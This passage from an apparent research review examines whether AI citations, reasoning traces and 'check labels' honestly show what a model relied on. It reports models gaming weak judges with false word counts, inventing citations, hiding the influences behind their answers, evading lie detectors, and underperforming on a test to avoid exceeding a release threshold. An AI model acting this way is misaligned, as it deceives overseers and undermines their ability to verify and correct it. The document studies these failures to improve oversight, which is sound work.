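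Abbas and colleagues also tested whether software that judges support could identify the answers that came from memory, but it did no better than chance. They argue that this is unavoidable because a post-rationalized citation agrees with its claim. That is true in ordinary use, but their experiment doesn't show it, because the altered passages gave a different date from the answer. A good support checker should have noticed the contradiction, but the small models they used missed it.

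Their best detector instead compares how strongly the model favours a value with and without the passages. But at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory, so an overseer checking those claims would mostly be investigating faithful citations.

### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. After giving the answer, the model had to either open a citation bracket or end the sentence. The researchers copied some of its internal values from one run into the other and measured how much this changed its preference.

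An early part of the model seems to mark "Uganda" in the question as a name that also appears in the document. Copying the internal values at that one word between runs was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question is the same in both. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those that affected the citation most. They would probably matter more if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Strengthening the citation-related parts of the model by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right.

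Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues and may run partly in parallel with answering. This would help explain why planting a name can divert a citation. But they studied one fairly small model, mostly with a single document at a time, and did not trace how it produced its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. The irrelevant documents were also about other subjects, so matching names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test.

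### Whether models report what influenced them

Researchers have found similar problems in the reasoning that models write before they answer. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In a 2025 study, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

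Young repeated the test with 12 open models and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. Some of the difference between studies comes from the grading. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. A higher rate in a newer study therefore doesn't show that newer models are more honest unless both studies used the same grader.

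Young's keyword search found that models acknowledged a hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, although an answer may have less room for such details. In either case, a check label is part of the answer, so it could omit an influence that the reasoning mentions.

Models trained to reason at length acknowledge cues more often than ordinary models, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). But *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports that explanations from newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, still omitted some factors that changed the models' decisions and stressed others that had little influence.

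An incomplete explanation can still help predict a model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by asking a second model to predict how the first will answer altered versions of a question, with and without the first model's explanation. The explanations improved the predictions. Such explanations may be enough for an overseer who wants to anticipate a model's mistakes, even if they don't fully account for what the model used.

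Developers' latest disclosures are mixed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI found less faithful reasoning in GPT-6 Astra than in an earlier model in some scenarios. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in its more powerful models. Davies and Bearman describe three ways reasoning can mislead: a model may write it to justify an answer it has already reached, use the text to support a computation that the words don't describe, or hide information in its choice of words. No single test detects all three, and no leading developer reports a full set of tests.

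Asking a model what would change its answer is a promising alternative for check labels. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. Larger models succeeded more often, gaining about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) shows that training can also help. Two models learned to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own answers, and both also improved on questions with planted hints.

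A trainer could adapt this to the date of the council vote. The model would predict whether its answer would change if the minutes gave a different date. The trainer would then change the date in the minutes, run the model again, and reward it if the prediction was right, which a program can check by comparing dates. A model that answered from memory and correctly predicted that its answer would stay the same could then get as much reward as one that had used the minutes.

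## Experiments on false labels and on rewards for honesty

A program can grade a model's prediction about a date, but in training a person or an LLM judge would grade most check labels by reading them, without running the check. This could teach a model to write labels that only look checkable. Suppose the model claims that the council approved the cycle lanes on 14 March 2023 and names "item 7 of the minutes" as the check, but item 7 is about parking. The wrong label could have any of three causes.

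| Cause | How the wrong label came about | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | The model misremembered the item | It names the same item when it gains nothing by doing so |
| Reward hacking | Training rewarded labels that name a specific record, right or wrong | Such labels become rarer when the trainer stops rewarding them |
| Strategic deception | The model had information that the label was wrong and used it to get the claim accepted | It gives the right item when it has no reason to mislead |

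These causes need different remedies. A model that can open the minutes will make fewer plain errors. If the trainer looks up item 7 before rewarding the label, the model won't be rewarded for inventing an item. But a model that deceives strategically could still look for false labels that the trainer is unlikely to look up.

Strategic deception is the hardest of the three to show, because researchers have to know what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, separately from whether those beliefs are accurate. It found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss why clear examples of strategic deception are difficult to obtain. Researchers often train a model to say something false, but the model may have come to believe it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving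 found that many models trained this way do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier tests of lie detectors hard to interpret.

### What raters reward

Preference tuning can reward citations that support nothing if people like to see them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed over 12,000 votes from a website where users asked a question and compared answers from two anonymous models with web search. For about 800 conversations, a language model also read the cited pages and judged whether they supported the claims. Answers with more supporting citations won more often, but so did answers with more irrelevant ones. An increase of one unit on the study's scale multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.33 for supporting citations and about 1.31 for irrelevant ones (coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273).

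These are correlations, so the irrelevant citations may not have won the votes themselves. Models that read more web pages also cited more sources, and users may have liked their fuller answers. But a reward model trained to predict people's votes could learn the correlation whatever its cause. Adding irrelevant citations would then increase the reward a language model gets in training, and it is much easier than searching more widely.

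Researchers judging scientific answers seem less easily swayed by extra citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who had access to the cited papers. With length and content held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. An answer whose citations were one standard deviation more diverse was 1.8 points more likely to win.

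The two studies conflict less than they seem. Hou and colleagues measured diversity by how widely and evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2 bits, while one that cites the same paper four times scores zero. Citing a new paper therefore usually raises both the number of citations and their diversity, which had opposite effects. The researchers mainly disliked additional citations that added no variety, such as repeated citations of the same paper. Search Arena users favoured answers that cited more sources, which differs from citing the same source more often.

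Replacing people with LLM judges may change the preferences again. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four open models, without the cited papers. All four favored diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did. One standard deviation more diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 points among the researchers. One model, trained specifically to judge answers, penalized extra citations by 12.8 points, while two others showed no clear preference about the number of citations. These judges could therefore reward a model for citing a wide range of papers it hadn't used, and they couldn't detect this without seeing the papers.

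Raters' preferences could also influence which claims get a label. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. People usually chose medical sentences, and they chose sentences with numbers 61.9% of the time. GPT-5 chose sentences with numbers at almost the same rate (61.6%), but one smaller model chose them only 48.0% of the time. The best model agreed with people on 62.7% of choices. Only one person judged each pair, so some of the disagreement may reflect personal taste. Preference tuning improved agreement by 9 to 12% in three of five models and hardly changed it in the other two. A trainer could use such ratings to decide which claims to label first, but the ratings show where readers want a source, which may not be where the model tends to be wrong.

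### Invented references after training

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied whether post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant, makes models cite more works that don't exist. Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before querying any model.

The study used 900 questions about American federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real works that few people cite, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi tested twelve checkpoints on these questions. Checkpoints are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. These came from three open model families with 8 to 70 billion parameters, with each family tested at four stages: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning, and the final release. None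 of the checkpoints had a search tool.

Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. Software looked up the citations in databases, and an LLM judge with web search rechecked the doubtful ones. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated. The table shows how asking for at least two citations changed the share of fabricated answers.

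| Checkpoints | Question alone | With a request for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| After post-training | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The difference between the two changes is 47.8 percentage points. A request for citations also tends to produce a longer answer, which has more room for invented references. To test the effect of length, the experiment included a prompt for a thorough answer of similar length that didn't mention sources. With that prompt, post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of answers, some 28 points less than with the request for citations. Length therefore explains part of the increase, but not most of it.

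Base models mostly ignored the request, so their low rate is not evidence of honesty. One of them cited something in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final version of the same model. Naboulsi then added three more checkpoints, including a base model that did respond to the request, and that model's rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Adding the checkpoints reduced the difference between the two groups to 41.5 points but hardly changed the increase in post-trained models.

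Naboulsi's prediction about where fabrication would concentrate failed. If inability were the only cause, a model should behave similarly when asked about obscure papers and nonexistent ones, because it can recall the obscure ones little better. If a reward for looking well sourced were the cause, Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise fastest for obscure works, where a real source exists but the model can't produce it.

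Fabrication on questions about obscure works rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final versions, but it rose about as fast on questions about well-known works. Each stage of training multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4 for well-known works. The multiplier for obscure works was 1.09 times as large (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), a difference that could be due to chance. In a larger test with fifteen checkpoints, the ratio was 0.93, meaning the odds rose slightly faster for well-known works. The larger test had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, compared with 73% for the original, so its failure to find one is more informative.

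Another result suggests that rewards alone do not explain fabrication. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference tuning, and they rose no further in the final versions. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to exploit, so much of the increase may come from copying the look of well-sourced example answers, although those examples might come from models that had learned the habit from raters.

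The main rival explanation Naboulsi considers is that post-trained models follow instructions. If someone asks such a model for two citations, and it has no search tool and can't recall a suitable work, it can comply only by inventing them. Instruction-following could therefore produce the same results without any flaw in the reward. To separate the explanations, someone would have to train the same model with different rewards, for instance one that depends on whether cited works exist and one that doesn't. Naboulsi therefore answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven", and makes no claim about deception.

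Naboulsi trained a simple program to choose between answers using only surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the names of authors and journals looked. On a model family it hadn't seen, it chose the final version's answer over the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. A reward based on this program would therefore favour more citations, not more convincing-looking ones. A reward for the share of claims that have a label could be just as easy to exploit.

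The absolute rates are rough. When Naboulsi checked 150 citations by hand, the process had caught 78% of the invented ones, and 78% of the citations it flagged as invented were invented. The models are fairly small and several were released in 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current frontier models.

These results are worrying because check labels repeat the request for citations at every claim. When Naboulsi told the models in one prompt that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. As a partial remedy, a label should likewise let the model write "a record probably exists, but I don't know which one". This option must stay separate from the label for value judgements, or a model could use that label to exempt doubtful facts from checking.

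### When nobody can see the evidence

People have worried for several years that training might make models more convincing without making them more accurate. The best-known experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), tested reinforcement learning with a reward model, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

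Training raised the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs by 24.1 percentage points for the stories and 18.3 points for the programs, but barely improved the models' accuracy. On the stories, the models learned to invent evidence or quote selectively. The programming experiment more closely resembles the use of check labels. People typically tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

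The story experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so the trained model could learn little beyond how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, supplied the full stories and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking.

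They reran only one of the two story set-ups, not the one that produced the 24.1-point figure, and did not repeat the tests with people. They also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but did not retrain the models trained on them. Even with these gaps in the reruns, the original percentages are poor estimates of what ordinary training does.

The flaws are relevant to check labels because some labels would put a trainer in much the same position. If a model labels the claim about cycle lanes as supported by a comparison with similar streets, and neither the model nor the judge has the data, the judge can reward only a plausible description of the comparison. A trainer should therefore avoid rewarding labels for claims when neither the model nor the judge can see the evidence. Such training can show reward hacking, since the reward changes the model's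 behaviour, but it can't show strategic deception, because a model that never saw the answer had no true belief to hide.

### False word counts and an honest second report

The experiment closest to false check labels comes from OpenAI. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to follow each answer with a confession, a second text that lists what a good answer should have done, assesses whether the answer did it, and notes any uncertainties. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

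For this experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak LLM judge to grade both texts. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model noted that it couldn't easily ensure the right counts and that they might not be exact. It then ended each sentence with the requested count. In the English translation OpenAI published, the third sentence ends with "(12)" but has 20 words, though the translation may have changed the word count.

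Each "(12)" is a claim that anyone could refute by counting. The judge could have counted too, but it often accepted the number instead. At the start of training it caught about half of the answers with wrong counts, and it caught fewer as the model learned to add the numbers. By contrast, the model's confessions came to report nearly 100% of its failures, even though the same weak judge graded them. The confession after the chef's letter, for instance, marked the word counts as a failure and said that the model had annotated the sentences but the first one didn't appear to have 12 words.

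This is good evidence of reward hacking, because the judge became less accurate as the model adapted to it. It is weaker evidence of strategic deception, because the published part of the reasoning shows that the model doubted the counts but doesn't contain a plan to fool the judge.

The confession also leaves the false counts in the letter, so it helps only an overseer who reads the confession. Someone who receives only the letter is worse off than if the model had written no counts. For this task, a trainer would do better to count the words with a program, so the experiment matters mainly for tasks where no reliable grader exists.

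### Why admitting a fault can be easier than hiding it

Barak and colleagues explain the result with an example. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests only 10% of the time, while a cheat fools the judge 50% of the time. Cheating then earns more reward. In the confession, the model only has to show how it cheated, which is easy. If a false denial also fools the judge 50% of the time, an honest admission earns more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time.

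The argument depends on the model keeping the reward for its answer. Suppose the answer and the confession can each earn a reward of 1, and the judge accepts honest admissions 90% of the time. The table shows the average total reward for a model that has cheated, first under OpenAI's rule and then under a rule that cancels the answer's reward when the model admits a fault.

| What the model does | Keeps the answer's reward | Loses it by admitting the fault |
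|---|---|---|
| Admits the cheat | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Denies the cheat | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

Under the second rule, denial earns a slightly higher reward. In terms of the audit inequality, OpenAI's rule works because the model can confess honestly and still keep the gain *g* from the false answer.

This is a problem for check labels because they are meant to help an overseer decide whether to accept a claim. If overseers reject claims whose labels reveal a weakness, and the developer then trains the model on those decisions, training again rewards the model for hiding weaknesses. To avoid this, the developer would need to reward the labels separately and keep them from affecting the ratings used to reward the answer. But then the model would get no reward for fixing the weaknesses its labels reveal, so the developer would still need another way to discourage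 those weaknesses.

The judge must also be able to confirm an admission. This is easy if the model points to a sentence with the wrong number of words, or admits that it never opened the minutes, which a log of its actions would show. It is much harder if the model admits that it chose the comparison streets badly. A judge who accepts every such admission would reward the model for confessing to faults that don't exist. The model could then attach a warning to every claim, which wouldn't help an overseer. This problem didn't appear in the word-count experiment, where confessions were also highly accurate when the answer had met the requirements.

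Research on lie detectors also suggests that the result of training depends on the grader. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a 2025 study from the research organisation FAR.AI, used detectors that read a model's internal activations during training. Models learned either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on conditions such as how many lies it caught.

A model can admit only faults it can recognise. Barak and colleagues found that confessions were more likely to miss a failure when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved intentionally. Rewards for honest reports should therefore do more to reveal reward hacking than plain error. If the model misremembers the date of the vote, it doesn't know there is a mistake to report, so someone has to check the minutes to find it.

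A confession may also omit things that nobody asked about. On some tests of whether a hint had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the model's reasoning. In August 2026, Anthropic made the related point that lie detectors test only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

### Thoroughness or honesty

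OpenAI also compared confessions before and after training in situations unlike the training tasks. After training, the model was more likely to list its misbehavior as a failure, whereas before it had more often said it was unsure. But in one test, it seemed to confess less often after training. The model had a reason to do badly in this test, because developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. Most of the cases where it seemed not to confess were borderline, because it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%.

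Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic studies similar methods, doubted that better confessions meant a more honest model. The untrained model already confessed fairly well, and nothing in OpenAI's tests clearly gave it a reason to lie in the confession. OpenAI's researchers had found no deliberate omissions in the trained model's inaccurate confessions, and they then found none in the untrained model's either. Marks concluded that training had probably made the confessions more thorough rather than more honest.

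The OpenAI researchers agreed that they hadn't chosen the tests to provoke dishonest confessions, and that the model confessed well without training. But they rejected Marks's initial suggestion that the model had merely learned which confessions the training judge scored highly. The tests used a different judge, which was instructed to check whether the confession mentioned a particular kind of misbehaviour. Marks withdrew that explanation. Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, added that the training judge tended to give longer confessions higher scores. A longer confession has more sentences that could count as an admission, and on some tests the model became slightly more likely to confess to things it hadn't done.

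A more thorough label helps an overseer whether or not the model is more honest. The difference between thoroughness and honesty matters when the model could gain by hiding a fault. The overseer most needs the label in those cases, and thoroughness learned where there was nothing to hide may not carry over to them.

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, in which Marks's own group tested models under pressure to lie. Ordinary honesty training, which taught a model to admit deception in its normal replies, raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five new settings. In three of these, the researchers had first trained the model to lie about a particular subject, and honesty training on unrelated subjects made it lie less about that one. Because pressure or training had produced the lies, this is better evidence about deception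 than OpenAI's tests, though it still depends on the models having believed the truth.

The group also tried to create a channel, marked by special tags, that would contain only honest text. Training never rewarded dishonesty there. In one version, the researchers gave the channel its own style. In another, they trained the model to answer questions honestly in the channel and lie in its normal replies to the same questions. None of this worked better than general honesty training with the tags added only at test time. The model often told the same lies in the channel as in its normal replies.

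Marks still thinks such a channel is possible, because models sometimes write openly in their reasoning about plans to cheat. But the results suggest that putting check labels in a separate field and rewarding only honest ones won't by itself keep the labels honest. Making the whole model more honest may improve the honesty of its labels more than any special format would.

The choice of training examples matters too. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes, after which they also admitted hidden objectives when questioned. The training taught them both to give false first answers half the time and to admit that those answers were false. According to Marks, an unpublished test without the false answers had almost no effect on later honesty. The model already admitted its mistakes every time, so the training had no dishonesty to correct. A trainer who wants honest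 check labels therefore needs examples where the model would otherwise write a false label, such as claims whose records are missing or contradict them. Easy examples, such as dates that accurate minutes confirm, would teach the model little.

Wu argued that the word-count experiment meets this requirement, because the model learned to trick the judge without anyone training it to be dishonest. Wu thought that trying harder to find the truth comes close to being more honest for most purposes. Marks replied that the experiment lacked a control. The researchers hadn't trained a model on the same task without rewarding its confessions, so nobody could tell whether the reward had made the confessions accurate. Wu expected confessions without the reward to be much less accurate. Marks expected them to stay as accurate or even improve, because in unpublished coding experiments, models that learned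 to cheat had not become worse at recognising their own cheating. The OpenAI researchers said they would consider running the control but called it technically cumbersome.

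## Studies of people checking labelled answers

Check labels are useful only if they help people check answers faster or catch more errors. Researchers have tested this with features that resemble parts of a label, such as highlighted evidence, links to sources and lists of the steps used to reach a number. The effects often differ between right and wrong answers, so studies need to report the two separately. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but catches no errors.

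### Highlights in the answer and on the page

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, prompted models to tag the key facts in a question and then tag the same facts wherever the answer used them. Readers see the tagged facts as coloured highlights. In the experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, with two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

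Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *PAGEGUIDE*, tested a browser extension that links its answers to highlighted parts of the web page. If someone asks when a recreation centre closes on Friday, the answer includes a link that scrolls to Friday's entry in the timetable and highlights it. In the experiment, 92 students each judged eight responses, four with the links and highlights and four without, and had up to three minutes for each. Half of the responses were wrong.

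Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, studied agents that search the web over many steps. In their system, a separate model reads the agent's log and picks out the pages the answer came from. The system then reopens those pages as the agent left them, with the same searches and filters, and highlights the relevant parts. Fourteen people did eight tasks each, four with this system and four with ordinary source links, and could read the agent's log in both conditions. They had five minutes per task and had to submit the right answer, so when the agent was wrong they had to correct its answer, not just reject it.

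The table shows the results without and with each system.

| System | Average time | Success on right answers | Success on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HoT* | 62 s → 47 s | 78.8% → 84.5% | 72.2% → 54.8% |
| *PAGEGUIDE* | 73 s → 67 s | 71% → 86% | 60% → 70% |
| *HANSEL* | 168 s → 130 s | 89.3% → 96.4% | 60.7% → 67.9% |

All three systems saved time, but the highlights in the first study made people much worse at catching wrong answers. If that study's two groups were about equal in size, this drop in accuracy is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on right answers is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

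Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. At the rates in that study, the highlights would save the overseer about four hours and lead them to wrongly reject about 51 fewer right answers, but also to accept 45 wrong answers instead of 28. Total mistakes fall, which is why the researchers expect the highlights to raise overall accuracy in ordinary use. But the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 3.8% to 5.6%. For someone whose job is to keep errors out, the benefits don't make up for this increase unless errors do little harm.

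This is probably because the highlights show only that an answer uses facts from the question. A wrong answer can use all the right facts but subtract instead of adding, and it gets much the same highlights as a right one. Readers seem to take the highlights as a sign of care. They could take a label the same way if it named only the arithmetic as the check on the cycle-lane injury figures.

The browser extension did better, probably because its highlights take the reader to something outside the answer that could contradict it. But readers still accepted 30% of the wrong responses and saved no time on them (76 and 77 seconds in the two conditions). On right responses they saved 11 seconds, from 82 to 71. Readers who find no support at the highlighted spot may search the rest of the page, which would explain the difference. The size of the overall saving is uncertain because the overall averages,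 73 and 67 seconds, are lower than the separate averages for right and wrong responses. That can't happen if they are all ordinary averages of the same trials.

In the study of web agents, the time saving is fairly convincing, but the accuracy figures are based on very few trials. Each condition had 28 trials with a wrong answer, so the rise from 60.7% to 67.9% means people corrected 19 instead of 17. Reliably detecting a ten-point improvement would take about 350 such trials per condition. Participants' confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct.

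### When an explanation helps

A theory in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) fits this pattern. It holds that an explanation helps people decide whether to accept an AI system's answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A clear and complete account of the system's reasoning may still not let them do that. For the date of the council vote, the explanation "councils usually vote on new lanes in March" gives the reader no way to find out whether this council did, while "item 7 of the minutes for 14 March" gives the reader a specific record to check.

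They also argue that for most tasks, the answer is hard to verify whatever explanation comes with it. When a claim takes weeks to check, such as the claim that the lanes caused the fall in injuries, a busy overseer can at best learn from the label not to treat it as settled.

Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways of judging whether someone relied on a system appropriately, by the outcome and by the strategy. Accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake by the first standard, but it may be sensible by the second if the system is usually right and checking takes a lot of time or effort. The studies in this section mostly score people by outcome. An overseer who skips a five-minute check on a trivial date would be scored as making a mistake if the date turned out to be wrong, even if skipping the check was the best use of their time.

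Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers fact-check claims with help from either a search engine or a language model that judged each claim and explained its verdict. The workers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. The paper concludes that such explanations may not reliably replace reading the retrieved passages, especially when mistakes have serious consequences. Current models give fewer wrong explanations than those of 2023, but readers used to good explanations may be less prepared for a bad one.

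A check label could fail in the same way if it is written as support for the claim. A reader who sees "The minutes confirm that the council approved the lanes on 14 March" may not check the minutes. The label "The claim is wrong if the minutes for 14 March record no such vote" would show them what to look for.

### Choosing and ordering the evidence

Incomplete or overlong evidence can hinder even readers who want to check a claim. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that *Telos* is an album by a band formed in New York City. Refuting it takes two sentences, one identifying the band as Forevermore and another placing Forevermore's formation in Indianapolis. A system that selects only a few sentences may omit one of these, while showing all the evidence makes them hard to find.

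Their alternative ranks all the sentences and reveals them one at a time, so readers can stop when they have seen enough. A language model builds the ranking by repeatedly choosing the sentence that adds most to those already chosen. Five people with a background in computer science each judged 20 claims this way and another 20 with a fixed set of sentences that a model had selected.

| Result | Ranked sentences | Fixed selection |
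|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong decision | 1% | 3% |
| Couldn't decide | 5% | 23% |
| Sentences read, on average | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from people reaching a decision more often. Wrong decisions were rare in both conditions, so the study provides little evidence that ranking prevents them. It also can't show how much the order mattered, because readers of the ranked list could read every sentence, while the others had only the selection. Alt and colleagues counted sentences rather than measuring time, and did not report accuracy separately for true and false claims.

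The instructions called for sentences that give evidence for or against the claim, which would suit check labels well. A model asked to support the claim about *Telos* might have left out Indianapolis. A decision required 1.88 sentences on average, and the readers read only 0.6 more than that.

### Claims linked to the steps behind them

When a model calculates a figure from data, it often has no sentence to cite for it, so the reader needs to know how the model calculated it. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that answers questions about visits to an online shop. When a reader points at a figure such as "31.3% of users abandon their sessions", a panel lists the steps that produced it. For this figure, the chatbot selected visits from mobile phones in South Africa, found that 67.3% of them added something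 to the cart and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second percentage from the first. The panel shows that the 31.3% is a share of all those visits, not only of the ones that added something to the cart.

The researchers ran two experiments with 90 online workers each, all of whom had jobs involving data analysis. Each person rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third of the workers saw only the statements, a third also saw the program code and its output, and a third saw the panel. In the first experiment every statement was right, and both the code and the panel raised the average rating from 0.93 to about 2.5. This result alone doesn't help an overseer, because a panel with no useful information might also have raised the ratings.

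In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. Two misreported a result, for example by turning "1,844 times higher" into "over 2,000 times higher". The other two came from an analysis that had skipped a step, so that a figure for visitors of all ages appeared as a figure for those aged 45 to 70.

| What the reader saw | Rating of right statements | Rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
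| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Panel of steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The panel looks very effective in this experiment, but it marked every error in red, both in the statement and in the steps. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether people believe a fact-checker that is always right. Participants never saw an error that the panel had missed, and after several accurate red marks, they might trust such an error more than they would have without the panel.

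The code is a fairer guide to how labels might work, because nobody had marked the errors in it. Seeing the code lowered the average rating of wrong statements by 1.6 points, even though 16 of the 30 people who saw it had no programming experience or described themselves as beginners. The program's output probably helped, since anyone can compare "1,844" with "over 2,000" without reading the program. But their average rating was 0.03, so as a group they neither believed nor rejected the wrong statements. Law and colleagues also note that they measured how accurate the statements seemed, which may differ from what people would do with them.

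They relate their results to an earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues on general factual questions. In that experiment, clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, especially when the display also highlighted inconsistencies.

### A measure of whether justifications expose errors

An ideal justification would lead readers to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this quality error verifiability and propose a way to measure it. Raters, who may be people or models, judge whether each answer is right, first without its justification and then with it. The measure sorts the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the first verdict was right. It then calculates the share of verdicts given with the justification that are correct in each group,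 and the score is the unweighted average of the four shares.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right.

| Answer | Verdict without the justification | Number of answers | Correct verdicts with it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Wrong | Accepted | 4 | 1 | 25% |

With the justifications, the rater's correct verdicts rise from 86 (80 + 6) to 88, but the number of wrong answers caught falls from six to four. The balanced score is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.25)/4 = 0.625, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A rater who accepted every answer would also score 0.5, despite being right 90% of the time.

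The balanced score averages all four cells, so a large enough gain on right answers can hide a loss on wrong ones. An overseer should look at the two cells for wrong answers separately.

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on a set of 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. All had passed a test in judging such answers. Each judged eight answers without the model's working and eight others with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it. Each condition had 152 judgements, so the difference is about four judgements and could easily be due to chance. The working is still unlikely to be a large benefit to readers like these, who could often tell whether an answer was right by working on the problem themselves. The percentages combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether the working hid errors or made people doubt correct answers.

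Weaker raters gained much more from seeing the working. Three small language models, judging without time to reason, went from 55.0% to 84.8%. This matters for oversight because the overseer will often know less than the model. But a rater who depends on the working is also easier to mislead with it.

### What training and scale do to justifications

For the rest of the study, the researchers used the three small models as raters because the models' verdicts agreed moderately well with the students'. They followed two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, through post-training, from the base model to supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and the final release. They concluded that post-training greatly improves accuracy without consistently improving verifiability.

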